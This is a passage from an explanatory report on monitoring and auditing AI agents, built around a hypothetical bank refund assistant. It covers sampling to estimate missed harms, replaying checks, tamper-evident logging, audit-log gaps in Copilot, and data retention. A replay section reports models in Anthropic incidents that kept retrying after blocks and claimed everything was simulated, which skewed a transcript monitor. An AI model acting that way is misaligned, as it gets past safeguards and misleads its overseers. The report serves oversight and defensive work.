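Suppose that staff read a random 1,000 of the day's allowed decisions and find nothing harmful. The check could still be missing some harmful decisions. By statisticians' rule of three, if a random sample of *n* cases contains no harmful one, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is about 3/*n*, or 0.3% here. If 0.3% of allowed decisions were harmful, a sample of 1,000 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time, since 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.05.

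And 0.3% of 99,000 is about 300 misses. The true average is half a miss a day, but the sample can't rule out 300, so recall could be anything from about 3% upwards. Meta has the same problem measuring violations that users rarely see, and gives only an upper limit on how common they are.

To get the upper limit down to one miss a day, staff would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen decisions a day for a month and find no misses. At a minute each, that is work for about 21 people. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) reports that YouTube had this problem with videos that break its rules, because uniform samples typically contained too few violations for an accurate estimate. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020), a machine-learning paper on rare matches, describes a similar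 difficulty. A random subsample may contain none of the rare errors, so the estimate comes out as zero.

The usual solution is to read a larger share of the decisions that look risky, then correct for the uneven sampling. The check gives each decision a risk score and flags those that score 0.60 or higher. Suppose 1,000 of the allowed decisions scored between 0.40 and 0.60, and the other 98,000 scored lower. Staff still read 1,000 decisions, but they take 500 from each group.

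| | Scores of 0.40 to 0.60 | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed decisions | 1,000 | 98,000 |
| Decisions read | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of being read | 1 in 2 | 1 in 196 |
| Each harmful case found counts as | 2 | 196 |

If reviewers find only one harmful decision, and it is in the high-scoring group, the estimate is two misses that day. The sample contains a much larger share of risky decisions than ordinary traffic does, so without correcting for this, one harmful case in 1,000 would suggest 99 misses.

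Pinterest's method, as Dobi and colleagues describe it, gives each item its own chance of selection instead of sorting items into groups. That chance is proportional to the item's risk score plus a small constant, multiplied by the number of views, since the company wants to know what people saw. For the bank, which counts decisions, the views drop out. If *p* is the chance of drawing a particular decision, the estimate is:

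estimated share of misses = (sum of 1/*p* over the harmful decisions in the sample) ÷ (sum of 1/*p* over all decisions in the sample)

The small constant gives every decision a chance of being drawn, including those with a score near zero. With a constant of 0.01, a decision that scored 0.59 is 60 times as likely to be drawn as one that scored 0, but staff will still read some decisions that scored 0. Pinterest gives items without a score the day's median score. The bank could do the same for decisions where the check failed to run, which would otherwise be left out of the sample.

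How well this works depends on how the check scored the misses. If they all scored just under 0.60, the staff in the example would find one about every four days, compared with one every 200 days from a random sample. But the check may also give some harmful decisions a very low score, and the weighted sample is worse than the random one at finding those. If staff review 500 of the 98,000 low-scoring decisions and find no misses, there could still be nearly 600 among the 98,000. The bank should therefore not rely only on the check's score, and could add a second model's score or later evidence such as a disputed payment.

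Mistakes by the reviewers cause a further problem. If they wrongly mark one harmless decision in 1,000 as harmful, a random sample of 1,000 will on average contain one false alarm, which by itself produces an estimate of 99 misses. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations and the reviewer wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless ones, roughly half of the violations it reports are false. They give a standard correction:

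true share = (measured share − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

Here *f* is the share of harmless cases that the reviewer wrongly marks as harmful, and *r* is the share of harmful cases that it marks correctly. The formula is sound but wouldn't help the bank much, because the bank's true share of misses is so small that a tiny error in *f* would outweigh it. Rereading every case marked harmful is more practical, since there won't be many. When Pinterest gets an unusual result, it sends the marked cases that influenced it most to specialists before accepting it.

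Reviewers can also mistake correct warnings for false positives. Anthropic found that staff had done this with some warnings about flawed training environments, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

Language models have made this reading much cheaper. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest cut the cost of labelling more than tenfold by using a model, with quality comparable to human review. A bank could plausibly afford 10,000 readings a day at that cost. It would still have to compare the model's labels with human labels, because the reviewing model may miss the same problems as the model that made the decisions.

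### Trying a new rule on past traffic

Suppose the bank is considering a rule that blocks any refund within seven days of a change of address. It can run the rule over last month's roughly three million stored decisions, count the refunds it would have stopped, and look at some of them. Engineers call this a replay. A log of only blocked decisions is almost useless for it, because the old rules allowed every decision that a stricter rule would newly block.

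Anthropic replayed several of its checks on the transcripts from its first three incidents. One check was the classifier that evaluates each proposed action before it runs in auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic also reran the models from points where the classifier would have stepped in, though only a limited number of times.

| Model in the incident | Share of actions the classifier would have blocked | What the model tended to do after a block |
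|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Tried similar actions and ran into further blocks |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Stopped attacking the real target |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely tried to continue |

Replay was even more useful on a different check, which reviews transcripts afterwards. This check flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, but it flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results. The model's insistence that everything was simulated had apparently skewed the check's verdicts too. A list of old verdicts wouldn't reveal this problem, so the bank needs to store the inputs for this sort of replay. A short record is enough only if the new rule depends on fields such as the amount or the date.

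A rule that catches all known harm may still be a bad rule if it also blocks harmless activity. Anthropic's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (pieces of words), probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. They would presumably have stopped the harmless exercises too, and Anthropic doesn't use them in cyber tests because they flag so much. The bank therefore has to replay its rule on ordinary traffic as well as on known fraud.

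A replay also becomes less reliable after the first block, because the stored transcript continues as if the action had gone ahead. A real agent would have received a refusal and might have tried something else. Rerunning the agent from that point helps if the bank still has the same model and a safe copy of its systems. Customers' reactions are harder to reproduce. For example, a fraudster who learns about the seven-day rule will wait eight days, and last month's traffic won't show that.

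### What would the blocked decisions have led to?

The bank sees outcomes only for the decisions it allowed, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. If the assistant pays an £80 refund to a fraudster, the bank may find out from a disputed payment or a later investigation. But the bank never learns whether a customer was honest if the check blocks the refund.

A blocked refund has no outcome to record, so the figure of 9.5 harmful blocks a day is the reviewers' opinion of what would have happened. The missing outcomes also make it hard to relax a rule. Suppose the bank wants to raise the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 to turn away fewer honest customers. Its records will show how many more refunds would go through, but not how those refunds would have turned out. A new check trained on past outcomes has the same gap, because all its examples come from decisions that the old check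 allowed. Recording more detail about the blocked decisions doesn't supply the missing outcomes.

The bank could learn what happens when blocked decisions are allowed by letting a few through at random. For example, it could release one in every 50 blocked refunds under £20 and count each result 50 times to estimate the outcome for all of them. This would cost very little. Releasing a blocked decision that might disclose one customer's balance to another would be indefensible.

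Another option is to run a check in record-only mode, where it stores a verdict on every decision but blocks none. Google Cloud's setting that lets flagged decisions through works this way. This is usually the right way to start a new check. The old check keeps blocking, while the new one runs behind it and flags some of what the old one allowed. Those decisions would have gone ahead anyway, so the trial adds no harm, and after a month the bank can compare the new check's flags with what happened.

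If the bank switched the old check itself to record-only, it would get outcomes for all 1,009 decisions that the check normally blocks each day, but it would also let through 9.5 harmful ones a day, or about 67 a week. That might be tolerable for a check on the tone of replies, where mistakes do little harm.

The bank also can't learn from record-only mode how people or agents will behave once the check starts to block, because nobody reacts to a check that never stops them. Mythos 5 kept trying similar actions when auto mode blocked it, and a persistent customer may do the same. The record needs a field for whether the bank was enforcing the check at the time, because otherwise an analyst who counts "blocked" verdicts will include refunds that customers received.

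## How can a reader tell that the log is complete and unaltered?

An investigator who opens the bank's audit trail in June to look into a March refund needs to know that the records are unchanged, that none are missing, and that they were true when the software wrote them. A log can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. Companies often offer signed logs as audit trails, but as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out, a signature protects only the records in the log.

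### Has anyone changed a record?

The basic protection is a hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the one before it. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for sealing records of agent runs, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta, who used it for timestamps. Here is a chain of three refunds, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Record | Contents | Hash of previous record | Own hash |
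|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £35 to account 4402 | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | £80 to account 7719 | a41f | 6d02 |
| 3 | £20 to account 1385 | 6d02 | c9b7 |

Each record's hash is computed from its contents and the previous record's hash. Suppose an employee who sent £80 to a friend changes the amount in record 2 to £8. The hash of record 2 becomes 15ee, but record 3 still contains the original hash, 6d02, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the break. Deleting record 2 would break the chain in the same place.

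He can repair the chain, though, by putting 15ee into record 3, which changes that record's own hash from c9b7 to 38d4. A computer could recalculate the hashes of a million later records in seconds or minutes. He gets caught only if somebody else has kept a copy of c9b7. The last record is even easier to change or delete, because no later record contains its hash.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (journal version 1999), dealt with part of this problem by using a secret key that changes after each record. The logging machine uses the key to calculate an authentication code for the record, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old key. An attacker who takes over the machine after record 3 gets the key for record 4 but can't recover the earlier keys, so he can't produce a valid code for an altered record 2. A second, trusted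 machine holds the first key, from which it can calculate all the others and check the whole log.

The attacker can still delete records, and the deletion will go undetected until the trusted machine next receives the log. Preventing deletion requires physical media, such as write-once discs or paper. Schneier and Kelsey mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

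### Checking one record out of 100,000

If a customer disputes one refund, an auditor who has only a hash chain must check every record between that refund and a hash she trusts. A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, called the root.

With four records, the software combines the hashes of records 1 and 2 into P, and those of records 3 and 4 into Q. The root is the hash of P and Q together. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the bank gives the auditor record 3, the hash of record 4, and P. She hashes record 3, combines that hash with record 4's to get Q, and combines P with Q to get a root. If it matches the root she already has, record 3 was in the log when the bank calculated that root, and nobody has altered it since.

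Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For the bank's 100,000 decisions a day, a proof needs 17 hashes, or 544 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each. The auditor also doesn't have to see any other customer's records.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a version of this tree for logs that keep growing. For a log of 80 million events, the proof that a particular event was included took 3 KB, where a hash chain might need 800 MB. The tree also allows a short proof that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, unchanged. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, while the bank makes just over one decision a second.

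Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, uses Merkle trees on a huge scale. *Right to History* (2026) applies the same approach to the actions of AI agents. But the proofs reveal tampering only if somebody requests them. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log isn't tamper-evident if its operator knows that nobody will check a record.

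### Keeping a digest outside the organisation

An employee who can rewrite a chain can also rebuild a Merkle tree, so the bank needs to anchor the log by sending its latest root, or another short digest, to someone outside the bank's control. Anchoring also exposes a fork, where an operator shows two versions of the log to different people. An auditor who sees only one version can't detect the fork from that version alone, because each is internally consistent.

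Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, added these protections to an agent's log one by one and tried each kind of tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events:

| | Plain log | Hash chain | Plus Merkle tree | Plus outside digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits caught | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletions caught | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering caught | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
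| Forks caught | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Median time per record (microseconds) | 20.3 | 48.2 | 48.8 | 47.6 |
| Bytes per record | 272 | 477 | 512 | 512 |

Apart from the forks, the hash chain missed only edits and deletions of the last record. The full system would produce about 51 MB of records a day for the bank instead of 27 MB, and the time it adds is negligible next to a refund that takes several seconds. About one record in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the software was preparing a digest to send out. These figures come from a prototype tested on one computer with mostly artificial activity. The only real data was 38 events from five runs of a coding agent, so a busy production system could behave differently.

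The prototype writes its digests to a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that writing one digest for every 100 records would cost $6,885 per 100,000 records on Ethereum and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. The bank probably doesn't need a blockchain. The researchers conclude that write-once storage is enough for internal audit, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if both sides already agree on an auditor. *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed permissions on agents' actions, uses such timestamps and aims for a type that EU law presumes to be intact.

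More frequent digests leave fewer records exposed. If the bank sends one every 100 decisions, an attacker can rewrite at most about a minute and a half of history undetected, compared with a whole day if it sends one each midnight. The digest doesn't contain the records, so the bank still needs a backup. The chain can also run over hashes of sensitive text, so that it can still be checked if the bank later has to delete the text.

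### Is any record missing?

An auditor with the log and the timestamped digests can verify that nobody has removed a record since the last digest, but she can't use them to detect a refund that was never logged, because it has no effect on any hash. *Mandato* therefore goes too far when it claims that she can verify completeness. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals.

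Sequence numbers reveal some of these gaps. If the application numbers each decision before it tries to store the record, a jump from 4,118 to 4,120 shows that record 4,119 is missing. To detect missing records at the end of the log, the bank also needs a closing record with the day's last number.

Records can disappear without any attacker. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) had several programs write to the same log file at once. With two programs, 9.66% of the records were silently lost, and with eight, 31.32% were. The software that read the file also skipped damaged lines without reporting them unless somebody counted them separately. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid losing records to simultaneous writes by having a single program do all the writing.

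Numbering the entries doesn't reveal an event that the software never tries to record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the reply and asks again, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar fault left tool calls out of the records of 19 out of 28 runs with one model, and all 19 records looked complete. Dai and colleagues noticed only because their test environment kept its own record of the traffic between the harness and the model.

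The bank can do something similar by comparing its audit trail with systems that the assistant can't write to, such as the payment ledger for refunds. Suppose the audit trail for 12 March contains 412 successful refunds, but the ledger shows 415 payments from the assistant's account, so three payments are missing from the audit trail. The logger may have lost them, the assistant may have paid them by a route that bypasses the logger, or a member of staff may have used the assistant's login.

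*Auditable Claims* describes a similar hypothetical case. An agent's signed log passes every cryptographic test and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four. The account is shared, so the auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth. The bank should therefore give the assistant its own login and have the payment system record which program made each request.

The comparison has to run in both directions. A payment without a record suggests that the log is incomplete. If a record has no matching payment, that suggests the payment failed or somebody invented the record. The bank can check emails the same way against the mail gateway's logs, and connections to outside websites against the network's logs. For conversations, it can ask the model provider for its copy of the calls. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the provider's copy matched their own ledger byte for byte.

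*Auditable Claims* also gives a short proof that this step is necessary. Suppose that on 12 March the assistant either makes 412 permitted refunds, or makes the same 412 plus a forbidden one that it doesn't log. An auditor who has only the assistant's log reads the same 412 records in both cases, so no way of interpreting them can give the right answer in both. Disproving a claim is easier, since one payment that clearly broke the policy is enough.

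### The gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can read and summarise a company's files. When it does, the company's audit log normally records which file it opened. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio found that if a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without including a link to it in the reply, Copilot gave the summary but the log showed no access to the file.

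According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman found the fault by accident when log entries he was trying to trigger for a product test appeared unreliably. An employee could therefore have caused the gap without meaning to, and one about to join a competitor could have used it to read confidential files. A hash chain would still have passed verification, because Copilot never wrote the missing information.

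By design, the log recorded Copilot's access to a file only as a Copilot interaction, not as an ordinary file access by the user, so customers had no second entry in the same log to compare it with.

Korman reported the fault on 4 July. By 10 July, Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft still said on its case page that it was trying to reproduce the problem. In August, Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish the next day. It rated the fault "important" but didn't give it a CVE, the public identifier that lets companies track a security flaw. According to Korman, Microsoft first told him this was because customers didn't need to do anything, and later that only "critical" faults in its cloud services qualified. On 14 August, it told him that it had no plans to inform customers.

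The fault was also older than he had thought. The security researcher Michael Bargury had drawn attention to it at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, according to heise's *AI assistant*, a German news report. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, doesn't describe any specific harm. But a customer would have needed the missing log entries to find out whether someone had misused the fault.

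A customer can check for gaps in a log by doing something that should be logged and then looking for the record. Datadog Security Labs did this with Microsoft's tool for building agents in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026). Its researchers changed an agent's settings, waited 24 hours and searched the log. They found no record of four kinds of change that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged. An attacker with editing rights could have removed the agent's login requirement, turned off the logging of its conversations, published the new version and extracted data, without leaving a record of any of these changes.

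Microsoft had fixed all four by October 2025. In November, Datadog reported that two of them were unreliable again, and in March 2026, Microsoft said it couldn't reproduce the problem. One successful test isn't enough, so the bank could have a program refund 1p to a test account every hour and send an alert if the record doesn't arrive within five minutes.

### What if the logger fails?

If the log's storage fills up or its network connection drops, the application must either stop or carry on without a record. Tallam favours stopping when controls fail, so an action goes ahead only if every applicable control confirms it has done its part. Schneier and Kelsey let the operator decide whether the logging machine may do anything while it waits for the trusted machine to confirm a new log.

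An attacker can exploit either policy. If the assistant keeps running when the logger fails, the attacker can disable the logger before stealing. If the assistant stops, anyone who can crash the logger can also shut down customer service.

During a logging outage, the bank can halt refunds and account changes while the assistant goes on answering questions about opening hours. For actions in between, such as sending a copy of a statement, the application can store records on its own machine for up to ten minutes, then stop these actions if the main log is still down. These temporary records are easier to tamper with, so the limit should be short. When the logger recovers, it should record when the outage began and ended and what the assistant did in the meantime. Otherwise, an investigator may mistake the outage for tampering.

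If the only failure is in the service that holds the outside digests, the bank can reasonably carry on. The agent in Bindschaedler and colleagues' system keeps running in this case, and the only drawback is that more recent records can be rewritten until the connection returns.

### Was the record true when the software wrote it?

A reader can't answer this question with cryptography. A hash is calculated from text, so the entry "£35 refunded" produces the same hash whether or not anybody refunded £35. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker has taken control of the logging machine. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), a mailing-list post, reproduces a message in which Kelsey warned that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

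Dai and colleagues tested this on aider, a coding assistant. They added a hash chain to its harness and then made the harness write false records. The chain verified in all 28 runs, even though the harness had left out the model's reply in 14 of them and added a sentence the model had never produced in the other 14.

They also made one deliberately subtle change to each of 115 finished records and asked people and AI models which copies had been changed.

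| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Comparing the records with the ledger kept outside the harness worked far better. In a separate set of runs, under rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. The researchers controlled the whole environment and made the alterations themselves, so a company's second record would probably have more gaps. Still, the result suggests that the bank should pay for a second source of records before more careful readers.

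Few companies will get an independent record by default. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, and in all of them only the harness wrote the record.

The first step is to keep the log out of the agent's reach. A coding agent that can edit files can also edit a log file in the same folder, either on an attacker's instructions or while tidying up. *Agentic process evidence* keeps the log store and the signing key where the agent's tools can't reach them. For the bank, this means the assistant has no tool that can write to the audit trail. The harness sends the records, using a login that can add entries but can't change or delete them. Jing also points to two NIST controls that support this arrangement, AC-5 on separating duties and AU-9 on protecting audit information.

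This prevents the agent from falsifying its own records, but a bug or a break-in could still cause the harness to write false ones. For payments, the ledger entry in the refund record guards against this because it comes from a different system. Approvals need the same protection, so the system that grants permissions should record them.

*Auditable Claims* describes an invented case in which an agent's chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the permissions server has no approval for it. The email broke the policy, which requires an approval from that server. The logged confirmation shows only that the agent's own software recorded a click under the user's name.

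Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that special hardware could one day prove that nobody has modified the program that all tool calls pass through. They haven't built this, but it would let an auditor rely less on the bank's word that nothing bypasses the log. For now, the bank's best safeguard is to have different teams run the payment ledger and the audit trail, because an administrator who can change both can make them match.

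## How much should be kept, and who may read it?

An investigator would like the bank to keep everything. But customers explaining a missed payment tell an assistant a lot, for example that they have lost a job or separated from a partner. A full log holds those explanations alongside account numbers and balances, and nearly all of it comes from conversations that nobody will ever need to investigate.

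A complete log is also a high-value target for theft, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), because it may contain the whole task, the model's reasoning, personal data the agent retrieved and details of its access tokens.

### A year of records

The bank's 100,000 decisions a day come to 36.5 million a year. Suppose a short record, with the verdict, time, versions and identifiers, takes 512 bytes, the size of the records in Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype. Suppose a full record, which adds the text the model read and wrote, takes 20 KB, or a little over 3,000 words.

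| | Short records | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Per decision | 512 bytes | 20 KB |
| Per day | 51 MB | 2 GB |
| Per year | 19 GB | 730 GB |

A full year of the bank's logs would fit on a laptop and, at an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, would cost about $15 a month to store. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call of the agents that sign up a bank's clients would be impractically expensive. At this volume, that looks wrong if only storage is counted.

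They have a stronger case about the cost of processing. Having a model read every full record once would cost the bank about $180,000 a year, at 5,000 tokens per record and an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. Having staff read them would cost far more.

Much of the text is repeated, because the same instructions and refund policy go into thousands of requests. If 12 KB of the 20 KB is standard text, the bank can keep one copy of each version and refer to it by its hash, which cuts a year's storage to about 290 GB. This doesn't improve privacy, because the remaining text is the part about customers.

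### Designs between the extremes

The bank can keep a short record of every decision but the content of only some. In the last design below, it saves the content of about 4,000 decisions each day and keeps it for a year: 1,000 that the check blocked, 2,000 that moved money or changed an account, and 1,000 chosen at random from the rest.

| Design | Held after one year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
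| Full content for everything | 730 GB | Exposes every customer |
| Short records only | 19 GB | Nobody can see what the model saw |
| Short records, plus all content for 30 days | 79 GB | Harm found late has no content |
| The same, plus some content for a year | 105 GB | Most old conversations are gone |

With only short records, the bank could not find the faulty account-history tool, or test a new rule on past cases if the rule depends on the text. Keeping content for 30 days would help with most complaints, but not with harm that surfaces slowly. Under a 30-day limit, Anthropic's transcripts of the January and April 2026 incidents would have been deleted before anyone searched them. Anthropic could keep those transcripts for months with little risk to anyone's privacy because they came from tests. The bank's transcripts are about its customers, so it needs a better reason to keep them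 that long.

Surapani and colleagues also suggest keeping full records for high-risk actions and summaries for low-risk ones. Srikumar and Nguyen would set the level of monitoring by deployment, so that an agent that checks loan applications gets much heavier monitoring than one that summarises meeting notes. Both are sensible, but if a model writes the summary "customer disputed a duplicate fee, refunded" and the bank deletes the conversation, nobody can check the summary. The structured fields in a short record are safer because the software filled them in at the time.

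### Sampling without losing the denominator

Engineers often save space by keeping only records of failures or flagged decisions. If the bank did this, its log for an average day would contain only 1,009 blocked decisions, and the block rate would appear to be 100%.

Suppose it adds a random 1 in 100 of the allowed decisions, about 990 a day. Now the log seems to show that the check blocks half of everything. The remedy is the same weighting that the bank uses to estimate its misses, so each record has to include the probability with which the bank kept it. Here a blocked decision counts once and an allowed one 100 times:

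block rate = 1,009 ÷ (1,009 + 990 × 100) = about 1%

Each record has to include its sampling probability, because the sampling rate can change. If an engineer raises the rate for allowed decisions to 1 in 50, the log records twice as many of them as before, and the uncorrected block rate falls from 50% to 34% even though the customers and the check behave as before.

The correction restores the total on average but can't restore detail. In the earlier example, the check allowed 1,900 refund requests in Polish in a month and blocked 100. A 1-in-100 sample would contain about 19 of the allowed requests, but could easily contain 11 or 27 by chance. Those counts would put the estimated block rate at about 8.3% or 3.6%, when the true rate is 5%. Weighting also can't recover a kind of decision that the bank had no chance of keeping.

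Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where engineers handled the volume by logging only a sample, such as one packet in 1,000. Sampling works for measuring traffic, but it breaks up sequences such as the four-step account theft. Since a whole year of short records fits in 19 GB, the bank has no reason to sample them. It should sample only the content, and select it by customer.

### Redaction and access

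Software can replace names and account numbers with placeholders before it stores a conversation, but it will miss some identifying details. "My husband, who runs the bakery in our village, is hiding debts from me" contains no name or number to remove. The software can also remove details an investigator needs, such as the account number that shows who received a refund.

The software can replace each account number with a keyed hash, a code such as X7Q2 computed from the number and a secret key. The same account always produces the same code, so an investigator can see that five refunds went to one account, but only someone with the key can work out which.

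Separate encryption keys limit what each reader can open. An engineer who compares block rates needs only the key to the short records. A fraud investigator can request access to the content of one customer's conversations, with a case number and an expiry date. The system that grants the request should record who opened what, and when.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) describes a working version of this for customer data. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open some of them, for instance after an automated flag, and every access goes into a log that the reviewers can't change or suppress. This is the company's own account of its controls. An access log is only useful if someone reads it, so the bank should regularly list every opened conversation that has no matching case.

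### Erasure and the append-only log

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company may hold only the personal data it needs, only for as long as it needs it, and must often delete it on request, but an append-only log is designed to make deletion hard. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for legal claims and for records that another law requires, so the bank can refuse to erase the record of a payment, but it would struggle to defend keeping the remark about the bakery.

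The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, dealt with a similar conflict in *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). Parts of the guidelines don't apply to a chain that one organisation runs for itself, as the bank does, but the EDPB suggests that the safeguards could be useful there too. It says the choice of technology doesn't excuse breaking the GDPR, and it strongly discourages storing personal data in the chain as plain text. In the 2025 draft, as PPC Land quoted it, the EDPB conceded that deletion from a blockchain "might be technically impracticable".

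The EDPB describes designs that store the text outside the chain and keep in the chain only a value calculated from the text with a secret key. An ordinary hash would be too weak for short entries. An entry that reads "£35.00 to account" followed by an eight-digit number has only 100 million possible versions, and a computer can hash them all in minutes to find the match. A thief can't run that search without the secret key. When the bank deletes the text and the key, the value stays in the chain, and the chain can still be verified.

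The bank can also encrypt each customer's conversations with a separate key and destroy that key when it has to erase them. This makes every copy unreadable at once, including those on backup tapes and write-once discs. It is the best available compromise, but it has several limits.

- A backup of the key undoes the deletion.
- Someone may already have copied the readable text into a case file or a test set.
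- The encrypted text still exists, and a future weakness in the encryption could expose it.
- The short record still shows that customer C-20718 asked for a refund at 14:02. The EDPB counts such metadata as personal data if it can identify someone.
- A conversation about a joint account concerns two people, and one of them may want it kept.

After the key is destroyed, the bank can still prove that a record existed at a certain place in the log, but neither the bank nor the customer can show what it contained.

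### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

A company can't always follow its own deletion policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had unlawfully used the newspaper's articles to train models. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, the publishers wanted ChatGPT's outputs so that experts could analyze how it drew on news content and how often it attributed false text to the publishers. They also accused OpenAI of destroying evidence through automatic deletion.

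On 13 May 2025, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats and outputs to paying customers of OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models. OpenAI had previously kept those outputs for 30 days.

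OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) called the demand vastly overbroad because it rested on speculation that something useful might turn up, and said it broke the company's promises to users. OpenAI also argued that the order was technically hard to comply with and conflicted with the GDPR. Dataconomy reports that District Judge Stein rejected those objections because OpenAI's terms of service allowed it to preserve data for legal requirements. The court refused to let a few users intervene because they weren't parties to the case.

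OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the judge signed on 9 October. The logs already saved stay accessible, however, and OpenAI must still keep data from accounts that the Times has flagged (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*). OpenAI said in October 2025 that it still held some user data from April to September, which only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

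A separate dispute concerned a sample of 20 million conversations, which OpenAI had drawn at random from December 2022 to November 2024. The Times had at first demanded 1.4 billion. The Decoder reports that OpenAI cited a computer scientist who considered 20 million statistically valid, while the Times wanted full access to show systematic copying and trends. OpenAI had the better argument for estimating how often something happens, since a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in a million would still appear about 20 times in the sample. But the sample could miss most of the copies of any particular article.

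OpenAI later objected to handing over the 20 million conversations as well, arguing that nobody had first narrowed them to the relevant ones, but it lost. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* states that the company complied after software had removed or masked private information, and under controls meant to stop the Times from copying irrelevant material.

The bank should therefore be able to stop deletion for only named accounts or dates, so that it can offer a court a narrower alternative to keeping everyone's logs. The order also didn't affect customers with a zero-data-retention contract, since OpenAI had never stored their text.

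### Zero data retention

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and these may include prompts, responses and classifier results. If OpenAI approves a customer for a zero-data-retention contract, it leaves that customer's content out of the logs, with exceptions. Some features, such as stored conversations and uploaded files, keep data until somebody deletes it. OpenAI also retains images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and it may withdraw the protection for particular models and customers to investigate severe risks. Anthropic's equivalent agreement may not cover data that a web search passes to other companies.

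When a response arrives, a bank with such a contract has to store everything it may later need: the inputs, the outputs, the exact model version, the settings and the verdicts. The provider keeps no copy of the calls, so the bank can't recover missing data later or check its own log against the provider's. It therefore needs a second recorder outside the harness, for example at the gateway that all model calls pass through.

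In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models, known as Mythos-class, and required 30 days of storage. Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works. Customers resisted, with Palantir pressing for irrevocable zero-retention guarantees and Nvidia limiting Anthropic's models to less sensitive work, according to Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns*.

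Both companies then moved towards logs that the provider's software can scan but its staff can't read. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that leaves the content with the customer, or encrypts it under the customer's keys, and sends OpenAI only the type of risk it has detected. Anthropic announced its version in September. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reported in November that customers in the early release must still keep 30 days of prompts and responses, but in their own cloud storage and under their own keys. Anthropic receives an alert without the related text.

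This improves privacy but gives the customer more work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to assign people to review the alerts. If the bank ignores a warning about a stolen login, nobody at Anthropic can open the conversation to see how bad it is.

### The case for privacy and the case for evidence

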